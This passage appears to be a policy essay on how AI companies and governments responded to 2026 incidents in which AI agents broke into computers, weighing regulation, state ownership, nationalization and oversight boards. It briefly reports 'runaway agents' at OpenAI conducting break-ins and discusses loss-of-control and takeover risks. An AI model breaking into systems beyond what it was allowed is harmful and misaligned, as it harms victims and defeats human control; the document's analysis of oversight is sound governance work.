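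His warning also came just after a cyberattack had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The government was treating the attack as AI-enabled, though nobody had established who was responsible.

### Comparing the main acts

| Act | Cost to whoever took it | Binding? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | None | No | Before the break-ins |
| OpenAI pauses training | Days or weeks in the race | No | After the break-ins |
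| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | No | After the break-ins, before release |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks on its next model | No | After the break-ins |
| California and New York pass laws | Some lobbying and enforcement | Yes | Before the break-ins |
| EU powers over general-purpose models begin | Enforcement staff, possible friction with Washington | Yes | Law passed before, powers began after |
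| White House accord | Very little | No | After the break-ins |
| US-China dialogue | Very little | No | After the break-ins |
| Britain seeks a G20 compact | Diplomatic effort | No agreement yet | After the break-ins |

Companies made the most visible sacrifices, but they acted late and could change their minds at any time. Governments made the binding rules, mostly before the break-ins. Those rules put little burden on the governments themselves because companies have to do most of the work.

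Safety spending would be another useful comparison if both sides counted the same things. Amodei gives staff numbers for Anthropic, which has moved dozens of people to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving more than 100 others. Some of that work protects the company from theft. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies have already paid to build and secure, so its budget would look small beside Anthropic's even if the government cared more about catastrophe. Comparing government grants with company budgets for the same kind of alignment research would be fairer, because a total labeled "AI safety" would mostly depend on what each organization chose to include.

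### Why did companies slow down?

Fear of liability may plausibly explain OpenAI's pauses. Breaking into computers is illegal, the victims knew who had done it, and OpenAI could easily afford to compensate them. Liability deters this kind of harm well. The pauses are therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would treat the risk of a disaster it couldn't pay for.

Fear of liability explains Amodei's behavior less well. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that new regulation shouldn't weaken existing liability and that a company that obeys the rules should still be open to lawsuits. A company that mainly feared being sued probably wouldn't ask for that. But he also wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, and Weil pointed out that this standard may cover little more than well-established precautions.

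A second possibility is that caution is good for business, in which case the delay was not much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when it announced the delay, and they rose 15.9% that day. Investors may have thought that a reputation for safety would attract customers, or that the delay would cost less than a scandal. They may also have been reacting to something else, since trading had been volatile from the start.

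Critics have long suspected a third motive, to burden competitors with rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. They could believe in it and also want rules that hurt competitors. Costly testing rules favor large companies like Anthropic, and a rule that slowed every company equally would help the leading companies stay ahead. Amodei also wants tighter export controls, which would hold back Chinese rivals.

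But a company that sincerely feared a race would ask for many of the same rules. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Any company in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer a rule that binds everyone, so its actions before a rule exists are better evidence than its requests. Judging by its actions, Anthropic is willing to give up something for safety, but much less than it thinks the whole industry should.

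### Why did governments do so little?

Ignorance partly explains the response, at least in Britain. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes Burnham learning about AI in a hurry. A week after he became prime minister in July, he posted a video asking whether AI could build a train. By his own account, he had to be persuaded to appoint a separate minister for AI. Four months later he was warning Parliament about loss of control. He seems to have responded to new information, with help from an institute whose job is to provide it.

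Trump's position is harder to explain by ignorance. By late September the companies had published accounts of their own break-ins, and he had discussed AI with both Xi and the companies' leaders. He may have doubted that small incidents pointed to large dangers, which is a defensible view, or he may have thought that slowing down would be worse because it would help China. In either case, better reports from the companies might not have changed his mind.

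Governments were also divided. Congress did little, but California and New York passed laws. Trump's administration resisted the kind of international rules that Burnham wanted. A chief executive can delay a training run alone, but passing a law requires agreement among many people who want different things. Amodei had made this point by June 2026, before the break-ins became public, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

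If the technology moves quickly, acting slowly may have a similar effect to indifference, even when the delay has other causes. Britain is waiting for much the same reason that OpenAI wants common standards, which is that neither wants to be the only one to slow down.

### One year and a few actors

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, while Trump refused to slow anything down. But companies and governments were making different decisions, so this doesn't show that companies are more careful. OpenAI was dealing with its own runaway agents, while governments were deciding what to require of other people's agents. A government that ran its own AI project might also pause after an embarrassing accident, or it might classify the accident and continue.

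The companies that slowed down are also a small and unusual group. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same incidents, hire from the same pool of researchers and watch each other closely, so their behavior isn't really two independent pieces of evidence. Meta and Google also had break-ins. The American government's approach depended heavily on one president, and another president might have acted quite differently under the same institutions and incentives.

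The responses of companies and governments were also connected. Anthropic announced its delay while Democrats were preparing to take over Congress, and a company that expects regulation has a reason to show that it is already responsible. If that was part of Anthropic's motive, some of its caution came from the prospect of state action. Burnham, in turn, relied on warnings from an institute that needs companies' cooperation to test their models.

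It also says little that the year passed without a catastrophe, since a 2% risk usually comes to nothing.

The conclusion would also depend on when the period of observation ended. In March, Anthropic had just abandoned its promise to pause, but by December it had delayed its next model even though no promise required it to. Burnham went from asking about trains to warning of a tipping point in about four months.

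## Does it matter whether the state regulates, owns or competes?

In 2026 governments mostly had to decide what to require of AI projects they did not own. A government that owned a project, or needed one to beat a rival, would have more to gain from speed, even with the same officials in charge, and there might be nobody else who could stop the work.

| The state's role | What it gains from speed | What it pays for a failure | Who can stop the work |
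|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Growth and tax revenue | Relief costs and some of the blame | The company or the state |
| Owner | Growth, tax revenue, profits and control of the AI | Relief costs, the lost project and most of the blame | Only the state |
| Competitor | A lead over another state | Relief costs, including for harm from the rival's project | Each state can stop only the projects in its own country |

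### The advantage of a second veto

A regulator can be useful even if it doesn't count all the harm. If a project needs approval from both a company and a regulator, the more cautious one decides whether it goes ahead. The regulator only has to be more cautious than the company and able to enforce its refusal. In the worked case, the company acting alone stops at a 10% chance of disaster.

| Government | Stopping point if the company must also agree | Stopping point if the government decides alone |
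|---|---|---|
| US government that counts 4.2% of the harm | 10% | 24% |
| Leader who expects blame a quarter of the time | 4% | 4% |
| State that counts everything | 1% | 1% |

Regulation by the government in the top row would have no effect, because the company would always stop first, but ownership would be dangerous, because the government would continue past that point. Taking over a careful company could also increase the risk. If the founders counted 30% of the harm, the company would stop at 1.7%, whereas the leader in the middle row would continue to a higher risk.

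A regulator with a veto can also refuse a project that is too risky even with every reasonable precaution, which ordinary safety rules can't do. Trout's risk-based fees would have a similar effect.

The US government has no such veto over frontier AI. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls for licensing, independent testing and legal authority to halt dangerous work, because nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards. According to the article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. Bills that large give a company a strong reason not to pause, and a safety regulator doesn't have to pay them.

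A veto has drawbacks too. The regulator may block projects that were worth the risk, and a company with a license may take it as proof of safety and do less testing of its own. Regulators may be too slow. Bostrom compares very rapid AI development to a military campaign, which has to be run by commanders using their judgment rather than by regulatory codes. He suggests placing government representatives inside the company. They would learn of problems sooner but might come to see things as the company does.

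### An argument against government involvement

One critic of AI regulation accepts that AI could destroy humanity but opposes giving governments more influence over it. The critic argues that governments think short-term, compete violently with each other, and favor small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense. Most of the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so governments would ignore it, much as they pass debt and climate change on to later generations.

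On this view, a government would restrict private AI while racing to use it in its own military, police and propaganda. The critic gives the example of nuclear technology, where governments strictly regulated civilian power but built enormous arsenals. The AI rules would mostly protect groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions. When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

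The critic also thinks a successful safety campaign could backfire. In 1970, environmentalists won a powerful American law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of projects they approve. The critic says the law now obstructs clean energy because oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack.

In reply, one commenter pointed out that President Biden's commerce secretary had given a senior post at the government's AI safety institute to Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on catastrophic risk. That would be strange if governments always put other concerns ahead of such risk. The same commenter argued that regulating private laboratories and building military AI are separate choices. Regulation might even slow military AI, because companies do much of the basic research for commercial reasons.

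The critic's conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. Even if a government ignored nearly all foreign and future harm, its veto could not make a company take a risk it would otherwise refuse. In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) describes a "grass is always greener" fallacy, which is to assume that governments would do better just because companies do badly. The critic makes the reverse mistake, inferring from governments' faults that companies would do better without them. Zhang thinks market pressure can make companies reduce risks on their own, especially where users can see the improvement, but users can't see a 2% risk of catastrophe, and most of its victims wouldn't be customers.

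The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks, because the United States built atomic bombs before it had a civilian nuclear industry, so regulating that industry can't have started the arms race. The critic is probably right that strict rules for companies would increase the military's share of AI development. But the rules would also reduce the total amount of development, so the military's larger share wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous.

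The claim that no government would consider rules against AI systems acting on their own has also become harder to defend. California now makes developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Britain's prime minister has warned of losing control of AI.

There is better evidence for the worry that safety measures could backfire. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Biden used its information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thought Hegseth probably meant the act's far stronger powers to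 compel companies. He also thought Biden's use of the act had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act didn't cover AI at all.

Rozenshtein considered two demands the government might make. It could demand Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract, or go further and order Anthropic to retrain the model without its built-in safeguards. Either would take away the company's veto. A law that let officials forbid dangerous work, but not order it, would avoid this problem.

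Regulation and military development are separate choices, but the same officials may make both. A government that needed a company's models for its military would be reluctant to shut that company down, and might exempt it from the rules. This is a good reason to keep the regulator separate from the defense department, but not a good reason to have no regulator.

### Owning a share

Several proposals in 2026 would have made the US government a part owner of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the largest ones, paid in shares to a public fund. The government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to "block decisions" that it thought would harm citizens, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). Sanders introduced a bill based on the idea in June, the LPE Project reports. Altman suggested a 5% stake in each leading company, according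 to a Financial Times report described in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Schneier (2026) warns that public ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' share prices. The government would then have a reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not it was ready.

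In the worked case, owning shares in the company could lead a state to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. A treasury that expected to gain $50 billion in tax and lose $60 billion from a possible disaster, with the other half of the harm falling abroad, would refuse the project. If it owned half the company, its share of the after-tax gain would add $50 billion, and the chance of a disaster wiping out its $500 billion stake would add $10 billion to its expected loss. It would then go ahead, because it would expect to gain $100 billion and lose $70 billion. A 5% stake wouldn't change its decision to refuse. If it owned the whole company, it would go ahead even if all the harm fell at home.

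If Levinson is right, officials care less about the treasury's money than this calculation assumes, and more about avoiding blame. They would find it harder to blame a company if the state owned the project, which might make them more careful or more determined to hide accidents.

Owning shares also doesn't necessarily give a government power to block a company's decisions. President Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and pointed to the government's roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. That deal came without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A similar stake in an AI company would give the government more reason to want faster development but no new way to prevent a disaster. Sanders's plan is better in this respect because it includes a veto.

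Taxpayers could also lose money if the companies failed for ordinary commercial reasons. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". A government that had bought a stake might be reluctant to impose a pause that could bankrupt the companies.

### For and against nationalization

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) says the government should take over the AI companies entirely and give their owners no compensation. He calls the dispute a question of sovereignty and says the people must win it. He suggests using the Defense Production Act. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and asks why anyone would leave such a technology with the people building it.

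Ackerman also complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in what he calls the "Security State", but nationalization could give that state more control over AI.

His plan would also face legal obstacles. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

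In an article for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks people learn which ideas work when companies try many of them in a market, whereas under government ownership officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes or generally applicable regulations.

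Thierer may well be right that nationalization would slow innovation, but if companies are taking risks that are bad for society, slowing it somewhat is the aim. His objection also does not rule out a regulator with a veto, as long as the same rules apply to every developer.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objects to government ownership for a different reason. He said in June that it could lead to mass surveillance, censorship and a version of China's social credit system, Fortune (2026) reports. This danger would remain even if a state project never had an accident, and such surveillance would make it harder for citizens to hold the project's managers to account.

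*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) makes a milder proposal. If the companies fail in the financial markets, the government would turn them into national laboratories under congressional oversight. The laboratories would pay civil-service salaries, give up the pursuit of AGI, and train models only when the public benefit justified the cost. Public utilities would run the data centers.

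Unlike most forms of ownership, this plan removes much of the profit from moving fast. But it depends on a government that wants such a laboratory. Several readers of the essay thought the current administration would use the laboratory for its own ends, and another objected to new spending when the federal deficit was already $1.9 trillion. Investors also don't seem close to rejecting Anthropic, which prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams. A government that took over a company at the height of its success would find it much harder to give up AGI.

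### One Western project

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI efforts into a single project, partly to stop American companies from racing each other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors make a race safer.

The research organization Forethought is less sure that a merger would help. Its 2024 paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that teams within one project could still race, and that regulation could slow a race between several projects. A single project could also lose the safety benefits of competition, because competing companies look for faults in each other's systems and want to appear more responsible than their rivals.

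Combining the companies' computing power in a single project might give the United States a bigger lead over China, and so more time to pause when the most dangerous systems arrived. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might respond by merging its own efforts or trying harder to steal American models.

Even with a bigger lead, the government might find it harder to pause than a company would, because a company can delay a model without admitting national defeat. If the government had told voters that it needed one project to beat China, stopping near the end would look like giving up the race, and the project's leader would have to explain the delay to the voters whose taxes had funded the project.

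Security is another uncertain benefit. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more valuable target. The government could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A small group might find it easier to stage a coup if no rival had similar AI and few outsiders knew enough to notice what was happening. Once the project was powerful enough, its managers could also ignore its rules.

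Forethought says this guess is very uncertain. It partly reflects the authors' view that the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals is below 10%, which they note is lower than many people think. They also assume that governments could regulate the worst effects of a race between Western companies. Congress hasn't done so in the two years since, which somewhat weakens the case for several competing companies.

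### Company and government as checks on each other

Bostrom's "open global investment" model would keep AGI development in one or more companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The host government could still forbid a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. Bostrom thinks this would create a kind of dual veto, because the company and the government would both have significant power.

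He contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs so secretly that only a few congressional leaders knew about it. Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. A company with shareholders in many countries would find it harder to work in secret, and rival states might feel less need for their own projects if they could share in its profits.

For this to work, investors have to believe that the government won't seize the company. Bostrom would have the government promise not to nationalize it or single it out for punitive taxes, and perhaps write this into treaties. The company could keep data centers abroad. Several countries could even hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centers would shut down unless enough of those countries regularly sent signals.

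The main weakness is that the company and the government may want the same thing. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful shareholders would defend the company against confiscation. Those shareholders, who might include members of Congress, would have the same financial reason to oppose a safety order that cut the company's value.

In the single-company version of the model, the government could also subsidize the company and hold back its competitors, making the government its sponsor as well as its regulator. The double check would work better with several companies and a regulator that had no stake in any of them, though those companies would be more likely to race each other.

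### Making a state more careful

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could make its own AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should have one. Several of its ideas would also suit a state that only regulates companies.

An independent agency with the power to block work would give a state project the second veto it otherwise lacks. In her plan, Congress would create a board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's permission to train a much larger model or to use a new one for research. Engineers would first have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. The riskiest steps would need approval from a supermajority of the board.

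If five members each had an independent 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, a simple majority would approve it 16% of the time. Requiring four votes would cut this to 3%. The benefit would be smaller if the members relied on the same faulty test.

The board's powers would have to be binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, can inspect them and require the Department of Energy to respond to its advice, but not to follow it. Even a board with binding powers would depend on the president who nominated its members. Nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. A board that kept refusing permission while China advanced would need a lot of political protection.

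Auditors from outside the project's management could stop its leaders from hiding problems. Federal inspectors general can already demand agency records and investigate complaints, and GAO can examine how agencies spend public money. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has enough AI expertise, so she suggests a special inspector general, like the one who monitored the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage, so that people who wanted the project to continue wouldn't be judging its danger. But few people understand both auditing and AI, and auditors usually report problems after they happen. Unless their findings went directly to someone who could stop the work, a model could do serious harm before anyone acted.

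Protected disclosure helps when workers know about a danger and their superiors don't know or don't want to know. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees challenge a safety decision before a three-person panel. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting dissenters in an AI project use a representative and stay anonymous. She would also let any worker stop a training run immediately, as workers on Toyota's production lines can. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, so one mistaken or malicious employee couldn't stop the project for long.

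People who spoke up would have uncertain legal protection. The government's Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether whistleblower law covers internal dissent channels. Contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger", but that is hard to prove for a disaster that has never happened. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Even with that protection, an employee might fear losing a security clearance or never working in the field again.

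Congress could also use the law that creates the project to require a halt whenever a model crosses certain danger thresholds, and to make the project's leaders regularly assess whether they could control more capable systems. Caution would be easier at that stage, before officials had spent years and billions of dollars on the project. A single national project could apply the same thresholds to all its teams, whereas a company may relax its own to keep up with a rival.

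But Congress can repeal a duty or exempt the project from it, as it exempted the Tellico Dam. Officials could also interpret a vague threshold leniently, so the law would need precise tests of what a model can do. Many of those tests don't exist yet.

None of these domestic measures can stop another country's project. In the version of the worked case where each state wants the lead for itself, a state gains $100 billion by cheating on an agreement to hold back. If inspectors caught cheats half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion to deter cheating. Better inspections would allow a smaller and more believable penalty.

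Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national laboratory develop ways to check compliance, such as monitoring electricity use, looking for undeclared data centers from a distance, and building controls into AI chips. This work could be done outside the secret project, so foreign scientists could help and their governments might trust the results more. Much of the technology still has to be developed. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but there is no comparable measurement of how dangerous an AI system is. An agreement would probably have to limit something easier to check, such as computing power, and countries would have to tighten the limit as developers learned to build more capable systems with less of it.
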